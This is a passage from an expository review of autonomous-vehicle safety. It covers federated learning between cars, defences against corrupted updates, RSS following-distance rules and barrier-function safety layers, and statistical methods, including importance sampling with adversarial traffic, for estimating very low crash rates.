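| Data from all four towns pooled | 63.3 | 33.3% | 36.7% |

Averaging the finished models a single time produced a network that could hardly drive. Models trained separately can represent the same information in different ways, so averaging their weights may combine unrelated quantities. FedE2E avoids this by translating three models' internal representations into a common form and training a new model to match their combination, using the fourth town's data on the server. The plain method reached 58.5 after five rounds of repeated averaging, in which every participant restarts from the same model.

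The model trained on pooled data had the best overall score and the best emergency braking, but the model trained only on Town 3 gave way correctly much more often. Pooling can therefore raise the average score while weakening a skill that a model learns well from one location's data. These models learned by imitation, so the results show how sharing data affects driving networks but not how it affects reinforcement learning.

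### Lost connections and corrupted updates

A car's update also has to reach the server before the fleet can learn from it. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) point out that vehicles compete for limited bandwidth and may leave network coverage before a training round ends. If a car that has met a rare event drops out before sending its update, the fleet can't learn from that event unless the car keeps the recording for a later round. Training newer perception models can take more than 16 gigabytes of memory, while a vehicle may have less than 12, so FLAD splits the training of one model between nearby vehicles. On a test system of small NVIDIA computers, it processed training data at 70% of the speed of centralised training.

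Faulty or malicious participants can also send harmful updates. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted two of their ten agents and combined the updates by plain averaging, the share of scenarios without a collision fell from 100% to below 15%. Their defence, SecApp, rejects updates that differ too much from the majority, and it kept the share at 100% in the same tests.

Such a filter could also reject the most valuable honest update, because a car that has met something rare may send an unusual one. SecApp wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of the honest agents in each of these tests, but this figure doesn't show whether those agents had unusual experience. Giving an unusual car's update extra weight, however, increases the damage if that update is corrupt. With recordings, engineers could check whether the rare event really happened.

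### Why companies keep their crash data

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023. All of them saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that many companies' cars collect the same data on the same streets around San Francisco. They considered privacy a manageable problem, since most already blur people's faces. The greater obstacle was what the data would reveal about the company:

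- how it defines a dangerous event
- how it has designed its sensors and machine-learning system
- where its cars fail
- who might be liable for a crash

Finding and labelling these events is also expensive. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people annotating data. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution can be the first to sell it. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, so the sample may overrepresent people who are willing to talk. They also note that the interviews present a Western viewpoint.

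The interviewees were more open to what they called "untrusted collaborations", in which companies improve a shared model without exchanging data. One interviewee's company was developing federated learning for this purpose. Several said they would be more willing to share data with academic partners, who could help a company's reputation without competing with it. Others wanted common benchmarks and standard data formats.

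Federated averaging does not fully fit these preferences, because every participant has to use the same network design, which companies want to keep secret. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared simulation platform containing road scenarios in which crashes are likely. Each company could test and retrain its own policy on them as often as it liked, without revealing its sensors or model. The choice of scenarios would still reveal some of the knowledge that companies regard as part of their advantage. For example, one interviewee's team had learned to treat a person lying on the road as a sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist.

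## Checking actions, on one car and between cars

Sharing experience prepares a fleet for the next time a rare event occurs, but the first car to encounter it has to act immediately. A safety layer can help that car because the layer's rules don't have to come from training. Waymo's validation layer and PlusAI's Guardrails each protect a single car. Checking becomes collaborative when cars exchange plans and adjust them together.

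### How a safety layer works

At each time step, the policy proposes an action *a*. The safety layer predicts where the car and the vehicles around it will be over the next few seconds, and the car carries out

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the predicted motion satisfies the rule} \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *a*_safe is a fallback such as braking. In the earlier merge on packed snow, a safety layer that predicted the collision would make the car brake, however highly the policy valued accelerating. But it could predict the collision only if its calculation allowed for the slippery road.

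Designers can also build the rule into the planner. In their 2016 design for a busy merge, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the learned policy choose only goals: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and which vehicles to let past or pull ahead of. A conventional planner then looked for a path that suited those goals, excluding any that left the road or came close to where another vehicle was predicted to be at nearly the same time.

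Some safety layers also operate during training. Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*. It predicts the motion of nearby vehicles and replaces risky actions, both while the policy learns to merge and during testing. They report far fewer collisions in simulation, even in dense traffic.

### A rule for following distance

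Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that such a layer can enforce. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes an accident. They accept that no car can avoid every accident, since a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

Their simplest rule covers two cars in one lane. The car behind must keep a gap of at least

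$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{gentle}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{hard}}} \right]_+$$

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes at only *b*_gentle, while the front car brakes at *b*_hard from the start. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

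Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the front car brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its 0.5-second response time, covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 metres per second. It then brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, and needs another 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the required gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

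When the gap is smaller than this, the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. It must then brake at *b*_gentle or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats the distance condition and the response as two parts of one rule, and notes that no car could carry out the response without some time to react.

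Comparing the two stopping distances is enough to prove that this prevents a rear-end collision, because the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the cars ever reach the same speed while both are responding as described, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and the proper response prevents one whenever the gap becomes unsafe.

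The proof fails if the front car slows down faster than *b*_hard, for example by hitting a stationary lorry and stopping almost instantly. The rear car, 43 metres behind and braking at 4 metres per second squared, would then hit the front car at about 14 metres per second. If the rear car braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would stop after 39 metres, just short of the front car. RSS permits harder braking, and a separate rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. But the 43-metre gap does not guarantee that it can.

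The required gap also depends heavily on the other values.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| No change | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 m |
| Front car travelling at 15 m/s | 54 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 68 m |

Designers could allow for the collision with the lorry by treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which may differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

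### Early tests of added checks

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a highway driving policy that chose once a second whether to change lanes, change speed or continue. They tested it in four kinds of simulated traffic, with 100 one-minute drives in each. The policy crashed in 2% to 4% of drives, even though a simple filter blocked lane changes that would cause an immediate collision.

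They then added rules inspired by RSS. The car had to brake if it was closing in too quickly on the vehicle ahead, and it could not move in front of a faster vehicle in the next lane. With these rules, it had no crashes in any of the four conditions, and its average speed fell by less than 1%. However, the rules are based on the assumption that no vehicle on a highway stops suddenly. The rules therefore prevented the policy's ordinary mistakes but did not cover sudden stops, one of the rare events from which a car most needs protection.

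A rule based only on distance also intervenes when the policy would have coped by itself. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by predicting what the policy would do next. At each step, their safeguard simulates many possible continuations, some in which the policy keeps control and others in which the safeguard brakes or changes lanes. It takes over only if

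$$Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{policy}} > c$$

where *Q* is the expected return for staying free of collisions and *c* is a threshold. The safeguard must also wait until the gap is below the RSS distance.

The driving policies in this study followed fixed rules, so only the safeguard used reinforcement learning. Cao, Xu and colleagues compared the safeguard with an RSS braking rule and with a worst-case planning rule that also allows lane changes. Each result in the table comes from 15,000 drives of up to 30 seconds in deliberately aggressive traffic.

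| Driving policy and emergency response | Collisions: fixed rule | Collisions: adaptive safeguard | Interventions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane; braking only | 61 | 54 | 92.6 → 58.3 |
| Stays in lane; braking and lane changes | 66 | 43 | 96.3 → 51.0 |
| Changes lanes; braking and lane changes | 106 | 78 | 167.7 → 80.5 |

Cao, Xu and colleagues report 20% fewer collisions overall. Interventions fell by 37% in the first comparison and by about half in the other two. The study has no condition without a safeguard, so these figures show only the advantage over other safeguards. Vehicles that cut in suddenly and then braked hard still caused crashes under both kinds of safeguard.

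The adaptive safeguard also had an advantage in the simulator that it would lack on a real road. It predicted the other drivers with the same kind of mathematical model that controlled them, so it only had to estimate each driver's settings. If a real driver behaved unlike any version of that model, the safeguard's predictions could be wrong when the car needed them.

### When two safe corrections conflict

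A check on one car usually relies on a prediction of what other cars will do. If those cars have safety layers too, their corrections can make that prediction wrong.

Suppose a ramp car and a highway car are both 60 metres from the point where their lanes meet, travelling at 20 metres per second. Both will arrive in 3 seconds, but they need to arrive at least 1 second apart. Each car's safety layer predicts that the other car will hold its speed, so it accepts slowing to 15 metres per second, which delays its own car's arrival to 4 seconds. Both cars slow down and are again due to arrive together.

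| | Ramp car arrives | Highway car arrives | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 3 s | 3 s | 0 s |
| Each car corrects separately | 4 s | 4 s | 0 s |
| Ramp car settles its action first | 4 s | 3 s | 1 s |

Having the cars choose their actions in order of priority resolves the conflict. If the ramp car chooses first, it still slows down, because the highway car's last known action was to hold its speed. The highway car then checks its plan against the ramp car's new one and can continue at 20 metres per second. Choosing first does not give the ramp car right of way, and it still arrives after the highway car.

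RSS avoids such conflicts in a single lane by making the rear car responsible for the gap. A car can therefore calculate the limit that each vehicle ahead places on its acceleration and obey the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if the front car also had to accelerate when another car approached fast from behind, a car in the middle might have to both speed up for the car behind and brake for the car ahead.

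### Sharing intentions over radio

Cars can also avoid wrong predictions by sending each other their plans. The ramp car might broadcast its position, speed and planned arrival time at the merge. But the cars still need an order of priority or a learned convention, because if both announce that they will arrive in 4 seconds and both revise their plans in the same way, the conflict returns.

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, train connected cars to cooperate among human drivers, who cannot take part in such an exchange. Each car's reward combines its own progress with that of the vehicles around it:

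$$R = \cos\varphi \; r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \; r_{\text{others}}$$

Valiente and colleagues look for a value of φ between 0°, where the car considers only itself, and 90°, where it considers only the others. In one of their merging scenes, automated cars together create a gap that none of them could create alone. One slows down to hold back aggressive human drivers behind it, while others speed up to make room for the merging vehicle.

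The same dependence makes cooperation risky. An action may earn a high reward if every car cooperates but cause a crash if one does not. Valiente and colleagues therefore prevent the policy from choosing actions with a high predicted risk, even if they would work well with full cooperation.

### Settling actions in turn

*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) ranks a whole group of automated cars by priority. If six cars with five possible actions each settle their actions one after another, the program considers at most 30 options instead of 15,625 joint actions.

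A car's priority is the sum of three scores, plus a tiny random number to break ties. It gets 0.5 for being on the ramp, up to 1 for how far along the ramp it is, and a score that rises as it gets closer to the vehicle ahead. A ramp car that has used 80 metres of a 100-metre ramp, with the standard gap of 1.2 seconds ahead of it, scores 1.3. A highway car with half that gap scores about 0.7, so the ramp car settles its action first.

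The program then works down the list:

1. It predicts the path of the car with the highest priority, using the action that the car's policy proposes.
2. It compares this path with those of its neighbours. Cars lower on the list continue with their last action, and a model of human driving predicts the rest.
3. If two paths come too close, it replaces the proposed action with the one that leaves the largest safety margin.
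4. It fixes the result and moves to the next car, which has to respect every path already settled.

A roadside station near the ramp would do this calculation and send the actions to the cars by radio. With a prediction of eight time steps, or 1.6 seconds, the calculation took about 28 milliseconds in the densest traffic, well within the 200 milliseconds between decisions.

The simulated traffic started with four to six automated cars and three to five human-driven ones. Without the checks, the collision rate was 0.16. It was 0.14 when the program checked three steps ahead, 0.03 at six steps, and zero at seven to nine. At 12 and 14 steps, it rose to 0.05 because errors in predicting the human drivers accumulated. At eight steps, average speed was about 5% higher than without the checks.

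The checks also ran during training, so part of the improvement may come from better training. As in the study of the adaptive safeguard, the program predicted the human drivers' movements with the same models that controlled them in the simulator, apart from 5% random noise. The method also cannot guarantee that every car will find a safe action. A car near the end of the list has to work around the choices of the cars before it, and a different set of choices might have suited the group better.

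### Barrier functions shared among cars

The checks so far accept or reject an action as a whole. A control barrier function sets a limit that tightens gradually as danger approaches. It is a function *b*(*s*) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. In its simplest form, the condition on the car's action is

$$\dot{b}(s) + \alpha\, b(s) \ge 0$$

where *ḃ* is the rate at which the safety margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but has to shrink more slowly near zero. If the condition always holds, *b* never falls below *b*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), so a car that starts in a safe state stays in one.

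Suppose a car at 20 metres per second follows another at 15, and the margin is the gap minus the distance the rear car covers in 1.5 seconds. With a gap of 60 metres the margin is 30, and with α = 0.2 the condition allows an acceleration of up to (−5 + 0.2 × 30)/1.5 ≈ 0.7 metres per second squared. With a gap of 40 metres the margin is 10, and the same calculation gives −2, so the rear car has to brake at 2 metres per second squared or harder.

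The guarantee holds only if the car can always meet the condition. If the vehicle ahead is stationary and the gap is 30 metres, the margin is zero and the car would have to brake at 13 metres per second squared, harder than the hard braking in the RSS example. Braking at 8 metres per second squared might still prevent a crash, but the guarantee would no longer apply. The designer would need a different margin to cover stationary vehicles.

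*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) combines barrier functions with multi-agent reinforcement learning on two levels. A higher-level policy, which the cars learn together, chooses one of five skills for each car: cruising, speeding up, yielding, or changing lanes to the left or right. A lower-level controller carries out the skill while satisfying barrier conditions for the road edges and every vehicle within sensor range, so each car in a pair protects the gap between them. The cars don't need to exchange messages when they act, because each one acts on what it observes.

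The method was tested in a driving simulator with 15 to 40 cars at a time. The table shows the share of cars that reached their destinations with one version of the method and with the best of four other learning methods.

| Scene | With barrier functions | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Intersection | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Roundabout | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.75 |
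| Tollgate | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the contribution of each level separately. When they replaced the barrier-based controller with an ordinary one, the success rate fell to 14% at the intersection and to zero everywhere else. When they kept the barrier functions but chose the skills at random, 94% of cars succeeded at merges, but only 68% at roundabouts and 65% at bottlenecks. The barrier functions therefore made the larger difference, while learned cooperation mattered most where many paths crossed or the road narrowed.

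Ahmad and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe if they start in safe states and always satisfy the barrier conditions. The observed failure rates of 1% to 3% do not contradict this, because the controller used a simplified model of how the cars move, and some failures may have been cars that got stuck. Even one failure in a hundred trips would be intolerable on a real road. Every car in the main experiments also ran the same method, so the results do not show how well it would work among human drivers.

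### What a safety layer can miss or make worse

A checker that uses the car's own perception inherits its errors. If the car fails to detect a stopped lorry, the checker treats the lane as empty and allows full speed. Even a smaller error, such as estimating the speed of the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second when it is really 15, makes a gap of 43 metres appear sufficient when the rule requires 54.

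Makantasis and colleagues added errors of up to 10% to the measured positions of other vehicles and still recorded no collisions, but they did not test what happens when a vehicle goes undetected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. This helps less when the systems fail for the same reason, such as heavy snow. The detector for unfamiliar situations described earlier could prompt the car to slow down, but it could not locate the undetected lorry.

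Radio can reveal a vehicle that the sensors miss, but only if that vehicle transmits. Pedestrians, cyclists and most human-driven cars do not send their intentions. If 10% of cars could exchange plans and cars met at random, only 1% of two-car encounters would involve two cars with this ability. Cooperation therefore cannot replace a check that works without messages.

Messages can also arrive late. At 20 metres per second, a car moves 6 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared just after transmitting, it will be 2.4 metres per second slower than the speed in its message by the time the message arrives. A lost message can undo the order of priority. If the highway car in the merging example never receives the ramp car's new plan, it may slow down as well, and the two will again reach the merge at the same time. A cautious design would assume no agreement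 with a car that has sent no reply.

A wrong message or observation can affect cars that are working properly. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that corrupting what a few cooperating agents observe can increase safety violations across the whole team.

Interventions create hazards of their own. Suppose a safety layer brakes a car to a stop from 20 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1 second to react and then brakes equally hard. The two cars will crash if the gap between them is less than 20 metres. Under RSS, the following driver would be responsible, but if the braking was unnecessary, the safety layer has still caused a crash that the policy alone would have avoided. In the aggressive traffic of the 2020 study, the RSS rule led to hard braking about once every 11 kilometres. None of these studies measured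 how many crashes their interventions caused.

### What verification can establish

The main argument for a safety layer is that engineers can verify it even when they cannot verify the policy. No one can test a driving network in every state, but the RSS distance rule is one line of algebra with a short proof. The proof holds whatever the policy proposes, so engineers can retrain the policy without proving the rule again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in formal verification, which applies mathematical proof to a model of the cars and their control rules.

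Having a proof is an advantage, but it covers only the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* notes that RSS describes positions relative to a lane, which leaves out the road's geometry and simplifies the equations of motion. Engineers still have to show that the real car brakes at least as well as the model, that its software implements the rule correctly, and that its sensors provide accurate inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that keeping the rules efficient and provable is a great challenge once they include junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

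A verified rule also prevents only the failures it covers. A following-distance check would not have stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses, because the problem was not the distance to a vehicle ahead. Each new kind of rare event may need another rule, which someone has to think of beforehand.

The safety argument is weaker when the safety layer itself learns. The adaptive safeguard of Cao, Xu and colleagues relies on estimated returns and predictions of how other drivers will behave, so the RSS proof does not cover its decisions. In HMARL-CBF the barrier conditions are explicit, but training adjusts the size of the safety region around each car. A proof that other vehicles stay outside that region is useful only if engineers also verify that the region is large enough.

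## Estimating a crash rate too low to observe directly

A proof about one safety rule does not show how often the whole car crashes. Measuring that directly means driving the car and counting its crashes, which takes an enormous distance for the most serious crashes because they are so rare.

### How many miles without a death

Let *p* be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving *n* miles without such a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a car with rate *p* would complete it at most 5% of the time:

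$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million, so a car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

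Measuring the rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. A count of *x* deaths varies by chance by about √*x*, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96/√*x* times the estimate on either side of it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Less serious events need far less driving. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for the human rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

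Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Robotaxi fleets have since grown much larger. One that drives 4 million miles a week would cover that distance in about 16 months, but it would need 42 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of that size is already carrying the public, so Kalra and Paddock are still right that companies cannot establish a death rate by test driving before they release their cars.

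### When the software changes

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND inference also requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats thoroughly retraining the network, or moving to another country, as changing the failure rate. For example, some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses after an update in August 2025, and miles driven before the update could not have revealed the fault because it did not yet exist.

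If every major update resets the count, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets one such update a month logs about 17 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the rate is below about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

Discarding all the earlier evidence after a small change is wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it a cautious assessor can keep. In its example, the car stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The calculation then uses the least favourable beliefs that fit these statements.

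After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because it can't settle whether the car fails more often in summer than in winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

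Incomplete records weaken the evidence too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If its log shows four errors in 50,000 decisions but not their type, the errors could all be needless interventions or all be missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

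### Why a list of failures is not a crash rate

Adversarial traffic finds failures much faster than road driving. The red team described earlier made a policy crash in 85% of emergency-braking episodes. But the overall crash rate also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write it as

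$$\theta = \sum_i P_i\,\theta_i$$

where *P*ᵢ is the share of driving that consists of situation *i* and θᵢ is the probability of a crash in that situation. Adversarial testing provides information about θᵢ but not *P*ᵢ. If the car crashes in 85% of cases of a situation that occurs in one drive in 10,000, that situation adds 85 crashes per million drives. If it occurs in one drive in a billion, it adds less than one crash per billion.

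Engineers can therefore fix many failures without making the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They also show that targeted tests can remove more or less risk than tests drawn at random from ordinary traffic. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 kinds of situation. A kind that makes up only a ten-thousandth of traffic gets 100 tests, whereas random testing would try it about once. But if the fault lies in a kind that makes up 20% of traffic, random testing would try that kind 2,000 times instead of 100.

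Many testers measure scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that their tests include. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the car's speed into seven ranges, the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist into five, the angle of approach into eight and the starting distance into nine. After more than 1,000 simulated scenarios, it reports 100% coverage of each variable. However, these ranges form 2,520 combinations, and 1,000 scenarios can include at most 40% of them. Even covering every combination would not give a crash rate, because it would not show how often each one occurs.

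Coverage also describes the tests, not the car. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) counted the different situations that up to five simulated pedestrians created on a straight 99-metre road, regardless of whether the car passed the tests. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making made the tests more useful but lowered coverage. They stepped into the car's path sooner, which ended each test before many situations had arisen.

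It is also impossible to list every situation in advance. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that labels chosen by experts cannot reveal a scenario that none of the labels describes. It also describes a method for calculating how much data is needed to include an assumed extra category with a chosen probability. For a single missing category, this is equivalent to the zero-failure rule. If the category makes up one scenario in a million, a dataset needs about 3 million scenarios for a 95% chance of containing it.

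Sharing data can help testers collect scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that gives testers access to several organisations' scenario databases through a common interface. But testers still have to decide when they have enough scenarios. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) examines testing at several companies, where practitioners did not describe any established way to tell when scenarios are complete or realistic enough.

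### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in a test and then corrects the result for their true frequency. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a particular drive *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test traffic. After *n* test drives, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}_A(x_i)\,W(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

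The indicator 𝕀_A is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the weight of the drive.

Suppose one ordinary drive in 10,000 contains a hard cut-in, the car crashes in 20% of these drives, and it never crashes otherwise. The true rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 20 crashes per million drives. The tester puts a hard cut-in into half of the test drives, so each drive with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 test drives, about 500 have cut-ins and 100 end in crashes. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, or 20 crashes per million drives, which matches the true rate.

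In this example, estimating the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 270 test drives, compared with 1.5 million ordinary ones.

Real traffic makes the weights harder to control, because every vehicle acts many times during a drive. The weight of the drive is the product of the ratios at all the steps:

$$W(x) = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here *u*ₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step *k* and *s*ₖ is the traffic state. If each ratio is only 10% above 1, the weight after 100 steps is about 14,000. If each is 10% below 1, the weight is about 0.00003. A few drives would then dominate the average. The test traffic should therefore drive normally at nearly every step, which keeps the ratio at 1 for those steps, and misbehave only at a few well-chosen moments.

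### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues trained a network to decide when vehicles in traffic should drive dangerously. They began with a model of ordinary traffic based on a large set of driving recordings from around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model assigns each vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, a left lane change, and a right lane change.

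At a critical moment, the program selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test and chooses a dangerous manoeuvre for that vehicle. The network outputs the probability that the vehicle carries out this manoeuvre. All the other vehicles drive as they would in ordinary traffic.

A state is uncritical if nothing the surrounding vehicles do there changes the expected outcome. In practice, the program identifies these states using an estimate of the chance of a crash within about the next second. It removes them from the training data and joins the remaining states together. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into the space this had opened. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between links the crash directly to the cut-in that made it possible. It also removes most of the noise, as the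 earlier theorem on gradient variance implies.

The researchers first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and only had to cause as many crashes as possible. As mentioned earlier, discarding 99.3% of time steps let them succeed at this task where ordinary reinforcement learning failed. In 80.5% of the episodes, no critical steps remained.

To estimate a crash rate, the network has to make the estimate as precise as possible, not the crashes as numerous as possible. The reward for a drive is therefore

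$$r(x) = -\mathbb{I}_A(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)$$

where *W*_π is the weight under the traffic being trained and *W*_b is the weight under the traffic that collects the training data. A drive without a crash earns zero, and a crash with large weights earns a large penalty. The network can reduce the penalty by making that kind of crash more common in its own traffic, which lowers *W*_π.

Feng and colleagues observed that when the traffic being trained also collected the data, the network could avoid penalties by never producing certain crashes, and the resulting estimates of the crash rate were too low. They solved this by collecting the data with separate traffic that always gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1%.

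### Where the 190 million tests come from

In the main simulation, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The driving policy under test crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of drives in ordinary simulated traffic, or about once in 6.3 million. The researchers wanted a 90% confidence interval that extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate. For 90% confidence the multiplier is 1.645, so

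$$\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{x}} = 0.3 \;\Rightarrow\; x \approx 30 \text{ crashes}, \qquad n = \frac{30}{1.58 \times 10^{-7}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{8} \text{ tests}$$

With the trained traffic, reaching the same precision took an average of 9.1 × 10⁴ tests, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic also made testing a second driving policy about a thousand times faster, without further training.

The car crashed in 0.32% of drives in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The number of tests needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights. In 91,000 tests there would be about 290 crashes, but about 30 crashes would have been enough if they all had the same weight. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) advertises a 99.99% reduction in test miles, but the reduction in this experiment was 99.95%.

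Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic to check their estimate. The weighted results matched those drives on the overall crash rate, the types and severity of crashes, and several measures of near misses. This is strong evidence that the method works. However, at the measured rate, 234 million ordinary drives contain only about 37 crashes. A type that makes up 3% of crashes would be missing from such a sample about a third of the time, so the comparison cannot rule out errors in the less common types.

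### A real car among virtual vehicles

The researchers then tested a Lincoln hybrid running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the urban test track at Mcity. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator. The car sent its position to the simulator by radio and received the positions of the virtual vehicles, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. It could therefore brake or swerve in response to virtual vehicles, and colliding with one caused no damage.

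The estimated crash rate on the highway loop was roughly one in a million. The estimate reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests, whereas ordinary traffic would have required about 25 million. At Mcity, reaching the same target took 117 tests, compared with about 21 million in ordinary traffic.

This speed-up, more than 100,000-fold, is much larger than in the simulations, but the two are not comparable. Testing with the full traffic model would have taken around 10,000 laps, so the track test used a simplified model. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions directly, so the experiment tested how a real car plans and moves but left out errors in perception.

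### What "unbiased" does and does not mean

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because its expected value equals the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the traffic model. If hard cut-ins are twice as common on a real road as in the model, the true rate in the earlier example is 40 crashes per million drives, but importance sampling would still give 20. More tests would reduce the random error in the estimate but not the error caused by the traffic model.

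Even when the traffic model is right, the test traffic may produce some types of failure too rarely. Suppose that in one ordinary drive in 100,000 the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary lorry, which the car always hits. This adds 10 crashes per million drives, bringing the true total to 30. But the test traffic was trained to cut in and produces the lorry only once in a million drives, so a drive with the lorry has a weight of 10.

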